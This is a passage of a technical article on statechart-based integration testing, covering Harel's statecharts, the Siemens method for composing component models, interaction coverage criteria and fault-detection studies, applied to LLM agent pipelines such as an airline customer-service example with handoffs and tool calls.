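# Statechart-based integration testing and the interaction faults of LLM agent pipelines

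## Components, interfaces, statecharts and agent pipelines

Integration testing checks whether pieces of software that work alone also work together. In statechart-based integration testing, an engineer draws a diagram for each piece, showing the states it can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. A tool combines the diagrams into a single model, and the engineer derives enough tests from that model to run every interaction in it at least once.

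Statecharts come from the aircraft electronics of the 1980s, where components exchange a fixed set of signals. Developers now also build programs from large language models that send each other ordinary prose, and these programs can also fail in the interactions between components even when each component works. A method built for fixed signals may not work for prose.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

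A component is a software unit that other units use only through its interfaces. Definitions vary in strictness. *Software Component Integration Testing*, by Rehman, Jabeen and colleagues, highlights the definition by the computer scientist Clemens Szyperski. He requires that a component have "contractually specified interfaces" and that outsiders be able to deploy it independently. The glossary of the ISTQB, which certifies software testers internationally, requires only that a tester can test the part in isolation.

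An interface is the boundary that components share, and a message is a request or piece of information that one component sends another across it. Both definitions follow Wild's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Interaction-based Integration Testing of Component-based Software Systems*, which treats every system of components as a system of messages. An interface contract specifies which messages may cross an interface, in what order, and what the receiver must return.

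A unit test runs one component by itself. Most components need others to do anything useful, so the tester replaces the others with mocks, stand-ins that return answers the tester wrote. An integration test runs the real components together. Both kinds of test need an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result is correct. The oracle can be a comparison with an expected value, a check against a specification, or a person reading the output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for test automation as a whole, because without one a person has to check the result.

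A mock encodes a developer's assumptions about a neighbouring component, and those assumptions can be wrong. Wild's demonstration system is a set of small personal-finance services. A gateway receives bank transfers and passes them to an account service that keeps the balances. Wild made a deliberately broken version in which the gateway labels each transfer with a UUID (a long identifier that mixes letters and digits) while the account service accepts only numbers. Each service can pass its own unit tests, the gateway against a mock that takes UUIDs and the account service against hand-written transfers with numeric labels. When the two are connected, the account service cannot read the first message it receives. Wild's tool exposed the mismatch by feeding the output of one component's unit test into the next component. Six of eight expectations about how the services should interact failed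 in the broken version, and none failed in the intact one.

An interaction fault is a defect that appears only when components work together. Testers look for such faults less systematically than for faults inside a component. In a survey by Mario Winter and colleagues that Wild cites, half the participants had fully automated their unit tests, but fewer than 21% had fully automated their integration tests.

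Testers cannot test every possible interaction, so they need a rule, called a coverage criterion, for how much testing is enough. The criterion lists the items of a program or model that a test suite must exercise, and each item is a test obligation. Coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test has met.

### Statecharts

Listing the interactions requires a description of what the components do. In late 1982 David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, met an engineer from Israel Aircraft Industries and soon began advising the company on the electronics of a new fighter, the Lavi. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls asking the engineers what happens when the pilot presses a certain button. They would open volume A of the specification at page 389 and read out the answer. Harel would ask whether that still held with an infrared missile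 locked on a ground target, and someone would find a clause on page 895 of volume B that gave a different result. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force had no answer.

The engineers did, however, describe the aircraft's behavior in terms of modes. They would explain that in air-ground mode, a certain button switches the aircraft to air-air mode, but only if the radar has no lock on a ground target. A rule like this is a transition, and a set of states joined by transitions is a state machine, which was already a standard tool. In *Statecharts*, Harel (1987) labels a transition $\alpha(P)/S$. The event $\alpha$ triggers the transition if the condition $P$ holds at that moment, and the system performs the action $S$ during the transition.

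Ordinary state machines quickly become too large to draw. A plain diagram needs a separate node for every combined state, so a system with two parts of a thousand states each needs a million nodes. A statechart avoids this in two ways.

States can nest. A system in an outer state is in exactly one of the states inside it, and an arrow that leaves the outer state applies no matter which inner state is active. Harel gives the example of a rule that pulling the yellow handle ejects the seat in all airborne states. A statechart needs one arrow for that rule, while a flat diagram needs one for each airborne state.

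A state can also have parallel regions, which are all active at once. In one of Harel's small diagrams, the left region has the states B and C, and the right region has E, F and G. When the system is in B and F, the event $\alpha$ moves it to C and G in a single step, while another event changes only the right region. The diagram shows the five states, and the reader works out their six combinations as needed. Regions can influence each other by broadcast, where the action on a transition in one region can be the event that triggers a transition in another.

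Harel tried the notation on a Citizen wristwatch. The finished chart implies that pressing two particular buttons in a particular order while setting the month will display the time, advance the month by one, sound the beeper and turn on the light, and the real watch does this. The notation was also easy to read. An air force pilot who had never seen a state diagram studied a Lavi chart on the blackboard for a couple of minutes and pointed out a misplaced arrow.

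Nesting and parallel regions add no expressive power, because one can always multiply the regions out into a single flat state machine. A global model of several components amounts to such a machine. But Harel recommends dividing a system into parts, each with its own statechart, rather than drawing one for the whole system. He also meant broadcast as a way of organising a description, not as a claim about how real components communicate. Separate components send each other messages, and the model has to represent those messages too.

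### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

A language model is a program that continues text. Its input, the prompt, typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any results that other programs have returned. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools that acts over several steps. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a Python library for building agents. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* describes an agent in this library as a class that gives a model a system prompt and access to specific tools.

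A language model produces only text, so it cannot change a booking by itself. It can produce a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that take actions such as updating a record, and those that are other agents.

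An agent pipeline consists of several agents that pass work to one another, usually through handoffs. A handoff transfers control and context from one agent to another, and it appears to the model as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that can pass customers to a refund agent has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`, which it calls to make the transfer.

An agent can instead call another agent as a subroutine and wait for its answer. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* reserves handoffs for cases in which the specialist should own the next response to the user, and Docker's *Handoff Tool*, written for a different framework, makes the same distinction. The choice affects testing because a subroutine returns a result that the caller can inspect. After a handoff, the sender has left the conversation and gets no reply that would reveal whether the receiver misunderstood the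 request.

### An airline's customer-service pipeline

A small example that OpenAI publishes with the Agents SDK is enough to show the problem. It has three agents and two tools, and its source code is also available in AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent*.

| Agent | Task | Tool | Can hand off to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Route the passenger's request | none | Questions and answers; seat booking |
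| Questions and answers | Answer common questions about the airline | `faq_lookup_tool` | Triage |
| Seat booking | Change a passenger's seat | `update_seat` | Triage |

That makes four handoff paths, two out of triage and two back to it. A passenger who asks about baggage and then wants a new seat has to go back through triage, because the two specialists aren't directly connected. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) derives 13 test obligations from this structure: three agents to reach, two permitted pairings of agent and tool, four forbidden pairings, and the four handoffs.

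The pipeline can be drawn as a statechart with one state for each agent that can be in charge and four arrows between them. The program stores which agent is in charge from one passenger message to the next. The seat booking state could also contain three nested states, since its prompt lists a routine: ask for the confirmation number, ask for the desired seat, update the seat. But the code contains only the arrows between agents. The routine is a numbered list in English, and the order of its steps depends entirely on how the model interprets that list.

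Suppose a passenger writes to the triage agent: "Booking LX4T9Q. My wife is in 14C, can you put me beside her? Not an exit row though." The triage agent calls the transfer tool for seat booking. The receiving agent sees the whole conversation so far unless the developer installs a filter. The library lets developers attach typed data to a handoff, but the airline pipeline attaches none, so only the transfer itself and a transcript cross the interface.

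The program's types cover some of this. The passenger's message is a string, and `update_seat` takes two more strings, a confirmation number and a new seat. No type records that 14C is the wife's seat and not the one the passenger wants, that "beside her" leaves more than one candidate, or that there is a condition about exit rows. The seat-booking agent would have trouble checking that condition, since the exit rows appear only in the output of the lookup tool, which the agent is not allowed to call. If the agent calls `update_seat` with "14C", the tool reports that it has updated the seat to 14C. A stricter schema could require a row number followed by a letter, but "14C" would also satisfy that.

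`update_seat` does enforce one condition: it stops with an error unless a flight number is already present. A small function that runs during the handoff supplies that number, so the tool works only after the handoff, though its argument list does not show this. In this demonstration the function draws a random number between 100 and 999. The placeholder is harmless, but it shows that a flight number can have the right form and pass the check without being related to the passenger's flight.

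### Exercising an interaction and detecting its faults

A test might send the passenger's message and record a trace, which is the sequence of messages, handoffs and tool calls. If the trace shows a transfer from triage to seat booking and then a call to `update_seat`, the test has met the obligations for that handoff and that tool, even if the call specified the wife's seat.

The lookup tool has a real defect of this kind. It searches the question for keywords in a fixed order and checks for "plane" before "wifi". If the agent passes on the question "Is there wifi on the plane?" as worded, the tool returns the number of seats, even though the right agent called the right tool and both the input and the output are valid strings.

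Kahani and Bagherzadeh define coverage in a way that makes the gap easy to locate. For a test suite $X$ and a non-empty set of obligations $O$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,O,W)=\frac{|\{\omega\in O : \text{some } x\in X \text{ has } W(x,\omega)\}|}{|O|},$$

where $W(x,\omega)$ is true when running test $x$ produces the required evidence for obligation $\omega$. For a handoff, the evidence is that the handoff took place. The percentage can establish no more than $W$ checks, and they state plainly that full structural coverage does not by itself guarantee semantic correctness, safety or output quality.

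Conventional software has the same gap. The board that NASA set up after losing the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 traced the loss to a ground program that reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds, although the written interface specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. Format errors kept the navigators from using the program's files for the first four months of the flight. Engineers fixed the formats, the files went into use in April, and the interface carried wrong numbers for about five months. The navigators could see within a week that something was wrong, but even months of live use, which exercised the interface thoroughly, did not reveal the cause. It was found only on 29 September, six days after the spacecraft was lost.

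A test suite can "cover" modelled interactions in two senses. It exercises them if every interaction occurs in at least one test. It detects a given kind of fault in them if every fault of that kind would make at least one test fail. Detection requires exercise, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a handoff it never triggers. But a suite can exercise every interaction and still detect almost no faults if its inputs never provoke them or its oracle accepts the faulty results. For pipelines of language-model agents, the questions are therefore whether tests derived from statecharts can exercise every modelled interaction, and which interaction faults would make at least one of those tests fail.

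## How component statecharts are combined into integration tests

To combine several statecharts into integration tests, a tester needs to know which outgoing events of one component match which incoming events of another, and which combinations of states the components can reach together. In *UML-Based Integration Testing*, Hartmann, Imoberdorf and Meisinger (2000) describe a method in which the engineer marks the matching events in the diagrams and a tool finds the combinations. They built the tool at Siemens Corporate Research for server programs that communicate through middleware, software that carries calls between separate programs. The engineer draws the statecharts in a commercial editor for UML, a standard family of software diagrams that includes a version of Harel's notation.

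The running example is the alternating bit protocol, a simple way to send messages reliably over a channel that loses some of them. A user gives a message to the Transmitter, which sends it over the channel to the Receiver and starts a Timer. If an acknowledgement comes back in time, the Transmitter cancels the Timer. If the Timer runs out first, the Transmitter sends the message again. Messages are numbered 0 and 1 alternately, which makes missing and repeated messages recognisable.

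### Labelling and normalising the statecharts

The engineer first names each connection between components. The Transmitter and the Timer share the connection `timing`, and the Transmitter and the channel share `txport`. The engineer then prefixes each event with the name of its connection, followed by a question mark for receiving or an exclamation mark for sending. So `timing?timeout` means the component receives `timeout` over `timing`, and `txport!data0` means it sends `data0` over `txport`. The notation comes from CSP, Tony Hoare's formalism for communicating processes.

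Hartmann and colleagues have a component send each event to exactly one other component and wait until that component has taken it, whereas Harel's statecharts broadcast events. They chose this rule because it most resembles how components call each other in COM and CORBA, the middleware they were working with.

A transition in a statechart can carry several events. For example, when the Transmitter is ready to send, one transition both sends the data and starts the Timer. The tool normalises the chart by splitting such transitions until each carries one event, with an intermediate state between the pieces. A component passes through an intermediate state without interruption, so other components cannot act halfway through. In the protocol example, each normalised machine is at most twice the size of its original statechart.

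For the worked example, Hartmann and colleagues also simplify the Transmitter. They drop the half that handles messages numbered 1, along with the acknowledgement to the user. That leaves two small machines:

| Component | From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Idle | `tuser?msg` | PrepareSend |
| Transmitter | PrepareSend | `timing!start` | TimerOn |
| Transmitter | TimerOn | `txport!data0` | MessageSent |
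| Transmitter | MessageSent | `timing?timeout` | PrepareSend |
| Transmitter | MessageSent | `txport?ack` | GotAck |
| Transmitter | GotAck | `timing!cancel` | Idle |
| Timer | Stopped | `timing?start` | Running |
| Timer | Running | `timing?cancel` | Stopped |
| Timer | Running | `timer?extTimeout` | Timeout |
| Timer | Timeout | `timing!timeout` | Stopped |

TimerOn and GotAck are the Transmitter's intermediate states. The external event `extTimeout` makes the Timer run out, so a test needs no hardware clock.

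Each normalised machine is a tuple $A=(S,M,T,\delta,s_0,F)$. $S$ is the set of states, and $M\subset S$ contains the intermediate ones. $T$ is the alphabet of transition annotations, each made up of a type, a connection name and an event name. The type is SEND, RECEIVE, INT (an internal action with no visible effect) or COMM (a communication between two machines). The function $\delta: S\times T\to S$ gives the next state, $s_0$ is the initial state, and $F$ contains the final states, in which execution may end.

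### Matching sends with receives

Let $A$ and $B$ be two such machines with no states in common, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 mark their parts. The composed machine is $A\#B=(S',M',T',\delta',s_0',F')$, where

$$S'=S_1\times S_2,\qquad s_0'=(s_{01},s_{02}),\qquad F'=F_1\times F_2,$$

$$M'\subset(M_1\times S_2)\cup(S_1\times M_2),\qquad T'\subset T_{12}\cup T_{\mathrm{COMM}}.$$

A global state is a pair of states, one from each machine. $T_{12}$ contains all the annotations of $A$ and $B$ except sends and receives on the connections between them. $T_{\mathrm{COMM}}$ contains one communication for each send in one machine that matches a receive in the other. A send and a receive match if they have the same connection name and event name.

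The transition function $\delta'$ comes from a decision table. Hartmann and Imoberdorf, in *System and method for functional testing of distributed, component-based software*, a Siemens patent on the method, explain that the table covers 128 combinations of transitions. Two rules are enough to follow the example. If one machine can send event $e$ on connection $c$ and the other can receive it, both machines move in a single step:

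$$s_1\xrightarrow{c!e}t_1\ \text{ and }\ s_2\xrightarrow{c?e}t_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(s_1,s_2)\xrightarrow{c\#e}(t_1,t_2).$$

When a machine exchanges an event with the outside world, it makes a transition and the other machine keeps its state. A send to or receive from the other machine produces no transition if that machine has no matching receive or send.

Although $S'$ is the full product, the tool builds only the part the components can reach. It starts from the global initial state and applies the table to the outgoing transitions of the two part states. It adds any new global state to a list and repeats the procedure until the list is empty.

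In the example, the tool starts with the Transmitter in Idle and the Timer in Stopped. The Transmitter can receive `msg` from the user, which is an external event, so the tool adds that transition. The Timer can receive `start`, but the Transmitter isn't sending it yet, so the tool ignores that transition for now. In the next global state the Transmitter does send `start`, the names match, and the tool adds a communication. The finished model has six states and seven transitions, three of them communications:

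| From (Transmitter, Timer) | Event | To (Transmitter, Timer) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, Stopped | `tuser?msg` | PrepareSend, Stopped | external |
| PrepareSend, Stopped | `timing#start` | TimerOn, Running | communication |
| TimerOn, Running | `txport!data0` | MessageSent, Running | external |
| MessageSent, Running | `txport?ack` | GotAck, Running | external |
| GotAck, Running | `timing#cancel` | Idle, Stopped | communication |
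| MessageSent, Running | `timer?extTimeout` | MessageSent, Timeout | external |
| MessageSent, Timeout | `timing#timeout` | PrepareSend, Stopped | communication |

The Transmitter's five states and the Timer's three allow 15 combinations, but nine never occur. For example, the Transmitter is never idle while the Timer is running.

The model also leaves out a race that could matter in a real network, in which an acknowledgement arrives after the Timer has run out but before the Transmitter has received `timeout`. The global state for that moment (MessageSent, Timeout) has no transition for an acknowledgement. This makes sense if the Timer runs out and sends `timeout` in one uninterrupted step, but it means no test from this model will include such a late acknowledgement.

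### Keeping the global model small

To limit the number of combined states, the tool adds components one at a time and, after each addition, removes states and transitions that make no difference to an outside observer. This procedure extends one that Sabnani, Lapone and Uyar (1989) of AT&T Bell Laboratories designed for communication protocols in *An algorithmic procedure for checking safety properties of protocols*. Their three heuristic rules cut the number of global states by one to two orders of magnitude while preserving observational equivalence, so the smaller model behaves the same when seen from outside.

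Hartmann and colleagues quote a result for Q.931, a protocol for ISDN digital telephone lines, in which composition without reduction would have generated over 60,000 intermediate states, while reduction kept the model at about 1,000. They have no comparable result of their own. In their four-component example, reducing after every step gave a final model of the same size as reducing once at the end, and the example was too small for the difference in running time to matter.

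The order in which components are combined also affects the size of the composed model. The worst case is combining two components that never communicate, because neither restricts what the other can do and the result can be the full product of their statecharts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend choosing the next component by the share of its transitions that can communicate with the model built so far.

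It's less clear how the reduction treats communication transitions. They are invisible from outside, so a rule based only on external behavior could delete the interactions that the tests should exercise. All three communication transitions remain in the Transmitter and Timer model, but Hartmann and colleagues don't explain why the reduction doesn't remove them.

### Reading test cases off the paths

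A test case is a path through the global model that starts in the initial state. By default, unit tests must cover every transition of a component's statechart at least once, while integration tests must cover only the transitions where components interact, which here are `start`, `cancel` and `timeout`. Stricter coverage criteria exist, but the tool doesn't apply them by default.

One test is enough for the Transmitter and the Timer. A path that covers all seven transitions looks like this from outside:

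1. The test sends `msg` as the user.
2. It expects `data0` on the way to the channel.
3. It sends `extTimeout` to make the Timer run out.
4. It expects `data0` again.
5. It sends `ack` as the channel.

None of the three communications appears in these steps, because the test controls and observes only the pair's external inputs and outputs. The second `data0` is good evidence that the Transmitter started the Timer and received its timeout. The test provides no such evidence for `cancel`, which comes last on the path and has no visible effect before the test ends, so a Transmitter that never cancelled the Timer would pass. Continuing with a second message might reveal the fault, depending on what a real Timer does when it receives `start` while already running.

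To run a test, a second tool turns the steps into calls on the real components. It sends `msg` by calling a method of that name on the Transmitter. To observe `data0`, it registers a stand-in for the channel, and the Transmitter calls the stand-in when it sends the data. The global model supplies both the inputs and the expected events that serve as the oracle. Hartmann and Imoberdorf add a time limit so the tool doesn't wait indefinitely for a missing event.

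The engineer can also choose how many components to connect at a time. Hartmann and colleagues first tested the Transmitter with the Timer, then the channel with the Receiver. They then joined the two pairs and tested only the `txport` connection between them. The tool generated seven tests in total, with one for the first pair, three for the second, and three for the connection between the pairs. It generated four tests when they connected all four components at once.

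They prefer the stepwise approach because smaller steps usually lead to a more stable system and a higher percentage of detected errors. But their experiment doesn't test this. They were still applying the method to Siemens products and had no fault-detection results, so seven and four are only the sizes of two test suites. They also found some redundancy in the generated tests.

### What the method assumes

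The method depends on several assumptions about the components and their models:

- The events form a finite alphabet, and each event is only a name. It carries no parameters or values.
- The model is correct. The tests check whether the implementation conforms to the statecharts, so a mistake in a statechart becomes a mistake in the expected result.
- Each component behaves deterministically, and so does the composed machine. The same event in the same state always leads to the same next state.
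- The tester can control the behavior from outside. This is why the Timer has `extTimeout`, and why the channel has an extra interface through which a test can make it lose data.
- Communication is synchronous, and actions happen one after another. The statecharts may have nested states, but not parallel regions or variables that affect which transition occurs.

Hartmann and colleagues warn that without deterministic and externally controllable behavior, "the generated test cases may produce incorrect results." They don't elaborate, but this could happen when a component may correctly answer an input with either of two events. The test passes only if the component sends the event on the planned path, so if it sends the other one, the test reports a failure where there is no fault. The run also leaves that path, so later interactions on it may never occur. The coverage the tool calculated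 from the model would then be wrong for that run.

Leaving out parameters is a severe restriction even for conventional software. In Wild's broken finance system, the fault was in the identifier that a transfer carried. The gateway and the account service could have used the same event name for the transfer, and the method would have matched them despite the fault. A model whose events are only names also would not show the wrong units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data.

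### Which assumptions later work relaxed

Siemens soon added data to the statecharts. Hartmann and Imoberdorf describe events whose parameters vary from test to test, with conditions that restrict the permitted values. In *UML-based Test Generation and Execution* (2004), Hartmann, Vieira and colleagues have engineers annotate the statecharts with test data, constraints and preconditions. In *Compositional Generation of MC/DC Integration Test Suites* (2003), Pretschner generates integration tests from concurrent extended state machines, which have variables as well as states, and applies the method to an industrial chip card.

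Parameter values can even come from an infinite set. In the models in *Learning and Integration of Parameterized Components through Testing* (Shahbaz, Li and Groz, 2007), a transition can accept any integer that satisfies a condition, so a finite number of transitions can cover infinitely many concrete messages. The set of event names is still finite, however, and a person or program has to find conditions that separate the values a component treats differently.

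Asynchronous communication is harder because the model has to include the messages waiting in queues, and Hartmann and colleagues expected this to cause scaling problems. In *Model-Based Testing of Asynchronously Communicating Distributed Controllers* (2024), Graics, Mondok and colleagues present software that lets engineers combine statecharts either synchronously or asynchronously. The software translates the combined model for model checkers, which are programs that systematically search a model's possible behaviors, and uses them to generate tests. They evaluated it on industrial railway controllers.

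Engineers also often have no model of a component they bought from someone else. Shahbaz, Li and Groz studied telecommunication services built from such components. Their method learns a state machine for each component by sending it inputs and recording the outputs, and derives integration tests from the learned machines. When a test result contradicts a learned machine, the method uses that result to correct the machine.

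Learning components separately also avoids some of the growth in states that comes with composition. In *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)*, Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025) note that learning a whole system whose components have $k_1,\ldots,k_n$ states means learning $k_1\times\cdots\times k_n$ states, whereas learning each component separately means learning $k_1+\cdots+k_n$. A bought component usually has functions the new system never uses, so Fujinami and colleagues search the reachable states of the components' product to find which parts of each component are worth learning.

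*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes how to learn a separate timed model of each component even when the tester can access only the complete system. The program implementing this method finished within its resource limits on 213 of 240 randomly generated benchmarks and on all six adapted case studies.

A learned model can stand in for a missing one, but it doesn't satisfy the assumption that the model is correct, because it describes what the component actually does, including its faults. A tester can use it to work out which interactions are possible, but needs another source for what should happen in them.

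Later work replaced the assumption of determinism with a different standard of correctness, a relation called ioco. *Quiescence in Concert* (Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold, 2026) calls it the de-facto standard for nondeterministic systems. Under ioco, a component may produce any output that its specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a component that sends nothing when it should respond doesn't conform.

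When specifications leave some behavior open, components can again pass alone and fail together. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans, 2023) gives the example of an automatic parking system with a sensor and a component that parks the car. Each implementation conforms to its own specification under a variant of ioco. Suppose the sensor reports that the way is clear, and then a person walks behind the car. The sensor beeps, as its specification allows. The parking component's specification doesn't cover a beep at that point, and its implementation ignores the beep and continues to park.

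Van Cuyck and colleagues propose checking the models themselves for mutual acceptance, which requires that whenever one component can send an event to another, the receiver's model specifies that event as an input in its current state. They prove that if two models pass this check and each implementation conforms to its own model, the combined implementation conforms to the combined model. The check would also be useful before applying the Siemens method, whose decision table gives an unmatched send no transition. The late beep would therefore be missing from the global model, and no test obligation would cover it.

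## Interaction coverage criteria and the faults they detect

By default, the Siemens tool requires the tests to run every communication transition in the global model at least once. A tester with little time might settle for calling every function in every interface, while a tester of safety-critical software might want every possible sequence of communications. Saglietti, Oster and Pinte (2007), in *Interface Coverage Criteria Supporting Model-Based Integration Testing*, propose many such criteria. Some use only the sequence of operation calls, while others also use the messages exchanged between components and the components' states. Their tool gives a cautious estimate of the testing effort for each criterion, so that a tester can pick the best one for the effort available.

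### From one operation to every path

Suppose an engineer draws more detailed statecharts for the airline's customer-service pipeline. The triage agent can transfer a passenger to seat booking on two transitions, one when the passenger asks for a new seat and the other when the passenger accepts triage's offer of a seat change. Because the passenger may have been with the booking agent before, that agent can accept the transfer in three states: it has no confirmation number yet, it has the number but no new seat, or it has already changed the seat once.

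| Criterion | One obligation for each | Obligations for this handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation | function in the interface | 1 |
| Every message | kind of request sent through a function | 1 |
| Every sending transition | transition that sends the message | 2 |
| Every receiving transition | transition that accepts the message | 3 |
| Every feasible pair | possible combination of a sending and a receiving transition | 6 |
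| Every path | sequence of transitions from the start | no fixed limit |

Each operation here has exactly one message because the transfer tool carries no data. If the channel in the alternating bit protocol had a single `send` function for both `data0` and `data1`, it would have one operation and two messages.

One test is enough to find a fault that breaks the handoff every time, such as a transfer tool that leads to the wrong agent. Other faults depend on the sender. When the passenger has said just "yes", the request for a new seat appears only in triage's question. If a filter removes triage's messages, the booking agent receives a bare "yes", and only a test of that sending transition can reveal the fault. Other faults depend on the receiver, such as a booking agent that reuses the old seat when a passenger comes back for a second change.

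A fault can also depend on both the sending transition and the receiving state. A booking agent that has already changed a seat might take the passenger's "yes" as confirmation of the earlier choice and book that seat again. Neither an outright request nor a "yes" from a new passenger would trigger this mistake, so a test has to combine the transition that sends the "yes" with the agent's state after a seat change.

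For a message $m$, let $\mathrm{Snd}(m)$ be the set of transitions that send it and $\mathrm{Rcv}(m)$ the set that accept it. The feasible pairs $F(m)$ are the combinations that can actually occur, so

$$F(m)\subseteq \mathrm{Snd}(m)\times\mathrm{Rcv}(m),\qquad |F(m)|\le|\mathrm{Snd}(m)|\cdot|\mathrm{Rcv}(m)|.$$

All $2\times3=6$ pairs are feasible here if passengers can return to triage at any point. If outright requests came only at the start of a conversation, the booking agent would never have a confirmation number when such a request arrived, and only four pairs would be feasible.

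Composing the statecharts identifies the feasible pairs. In a global model of two components, before any reduction, each communication transition corresponds to exactly one feasible pair, so the Siemens default is equivalent to pair coverage. The Transmitter and Timer are too simple to show the difference between the criteria, because each of their three communications has only one sending and one receiving transition.

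Path coverage can also reveal faults that depend on earlier events, such as a missing `cancel` that has no visible effect until the user sends a second message. But a model with a loop has infinitely many paths, so a tester has to limit them. In *Using communication coverage criteria and partial model generation to assist software integration testing*, Robinson-Mallett, Hierons and colleagues (2008) define criteria for send statements, receive statements and communication paths. For models with infinitely many paths, they recommend a restricted rule such as boundary-interior coverage, which distinguishes paths that enter a loop once from paths that repeat it. If a loop allows at most $n$ repetitions, another common rule is to run it 0, 1, $n-1$ and $n$ times.

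### Which criteria include which

Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every test suite that satisfies A also satisfies B. The coverage criteria form a hierarchy, assuming that every operation carries some message and every sending or receiving transition belongs to some feasible pair. Path coverage subsumes pair coverage, which subsumes both sending and receiving coverage. Sending coverage and receiving coverage each subsume message coverage, which subsumes operation coverage.

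Sending and receiving coverage don't subsume each other. Three tests can reach all three booking states using only outright requests, and two tests can use both kinds of transfer while always arriving without a confirmation number. Three well-chosen tests satisfy both criteria but leave three of the six pairs of transfer kind and booking state untested.

*A state-based approach to integration testing based on UML models* (Ali, Briand and colleagues, 2007) defines coverage criteria for a model that merges a collaboration diagram with statecharts. The collaboration diagram shows which objects send which messages, and in what order, to carry out a task. The statecharts add the state of each object when a message arrives, which the collaboration diagram doesn't show. Test cases are paths through the merged model.

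Nadeem (2007), in *Automated Testing of Object Oriented Systems using VDM++ and UML Communication Diagrams*, builds on this idea but takes the states from a formal specification. For example, a stack has three receiving states for `pop`: holding a single item, full, and somewhere in between. A path through Nadeem's model selects one receiving state for each message, so the number of paths is the product of the numbers of states. In one example, eight messages with two or three receiving states each give 1,296 paths.

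Nadeem's message/state criterion requires only that each message arrive at least once in each of its states. A single path can cover one state for every message, so three paths could be enough for the same eight messages. Another criterion requires every message sequence, regardless of state. Both criteria subsume message coverage, but neither subsumes the other. Nadeem recommends a combination that requires each state within each sequence, because it subsumes both and needs far fewer tests than path coverage.

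### Seeded faults in interacting classes

Subsumption guarantees that a suite meets more obligations, but not that it finds more faults. Researchers measure fault detection with mutation testing. They create mutants, which are copies of a program with small faults inserted, and count how many make at least one test fail.

Ali and colleagues built a tool for their method and applied it in one case study. The test suite for their most demanding criterion detected all the seeded integration faults, and they describe the results for the less demanding criteria as reasonably good. Nadeem, a co-author, names three of the fault types: a wrong initial state, a wrong calling state, and a transition whose target state is the same as its source state. These faults all concern states, which the merged model represents explicitly. The result is therefore good evidence that thorough coverage finds state-dependent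 interaction faults, but little evidence about faults in message data.

Pair coverage has a close counterpart in program code. *Generating Class-Level Integration Tests Using Call Site Information* (Derakhshanfar, Devroey and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of classes in which one calls the other. Its criterion combines each branch in the caller that leads to the call with each branch in the called class that doesn't run automatically. In the paper's example, a person who needs fuel refuels the car or, if lazy, takes the bus. The "not lazy" branch leads to a call to the car's `refuel` function, so a test should combine it with each branch inside that function that doesn't run automatically.

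The number of these pairs grows at most quadratically with the number of branches. The number of complete paths through the two classes can grow exponentially, so Derakhshanfar and colleagues rejected path coverage. Their tool, Cling, searches for inputs that reach as many pairs as possible.

An evaluation on 140 pairs of classes from five open-source Java projects compared Cling with EvoSuite, which generates unit tests, and Randoop, which generates random ones. All three tools had the same amount of time. Cling covered 49% of the branch pairs on average and up to 99%. Some of the uncovered pairs may be impossible to reach, so Cling's average coverage of reachable pairs may be higher than 49%.

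Cling's tests killed mutants that the other tools' tests had missed. The average gain was 7.7% of the mutants per class over EvoSuite and 13% over Randoop, and for some pairs of classes it reached 50%. Cling also found 25 integration faults that neither EvoSuite nor Randoop detected. These faults came from wrong assumptions about how to use the called class, so they are interaction faults in the strict sense. They are stronger evidence for testing interactions than the average gain in mutants killed.

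### Real faults in an industrial controller

Seeded faults may differ from the mistakes that engineers make. Holt, Briand and Torkar (2014), in *Empirical evaluations on the cost-effectiveness of state-based testing*, used real mistakes in a safety controller from ABB, a maker of industrial automation equipment. The controller supervises industrial machines and stops them when a safety device sends a stop request or when it detects a fault. It is a single component, so the study tests criteria for state machines rather than for interfaces. But the controller's statechart has two parallel regions, and some transitions in one depend on the state of the other.

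Eleven ABB engineers in Sweden, Switzerland and China were asked to add an extra-slow operating mode. One changed no code. Holt and colleagues inspected the other ten solutions and found 26 faults that the compiler would not catch. One engineer had added transitions between modes that should not be connected, and another had left out a transition that should fire when its condition already holds. The researchers then put each fault into a separate copy of a correct program.

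Holt and colleagues combined the nested and parallel states into a flat machine with 68 states and 349 transitions, and generated tests from it under six criteria. Three of these respectively require every sequence of two, three and four transitions from the start. All-transitions coverage requires each transition once, transition-pair coverage requires every two transitions that can follow each other, and round-trip coverage requires every path that starts and ends in the same state. Several suites can satisfy each of the last three criteria, so they generated 30 suites for each.

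They also compared two oracles. The weak oracle checks only whether the controller's record of its current state is correct. The strict one also checks the state's invariant, a condition on the variables that must hold whenever the controller is in that state. Eleven of the 26 faults involve events that the model doesn't specify, so the six criteria were applied to the other 15. The times below are for the strict oracle:

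| Criterion | Tests | Preparation and execution, seconds | Faults found, strict oracle | Faults found, weak oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 2 | 27 | 144 | 5 | 2 |
| Sequences of 3 | 143 | 645 | 14 | 11 |
| Sequences of 4 | 764 | 6,145 | 15 | 12 |
| All transitions | 166 | 6,450 | 15 | 12 |
| Round trips | 299 | 1,020 | 15 | 12 |
| Transition pairs | 1,425 | 32,160 | 15 | 11 |

The times and fault counts for the last three criteria are averages, with the fault counts rounded. Of the 30 all-transitions suites, 29 found all 15 faults and the other missed one.

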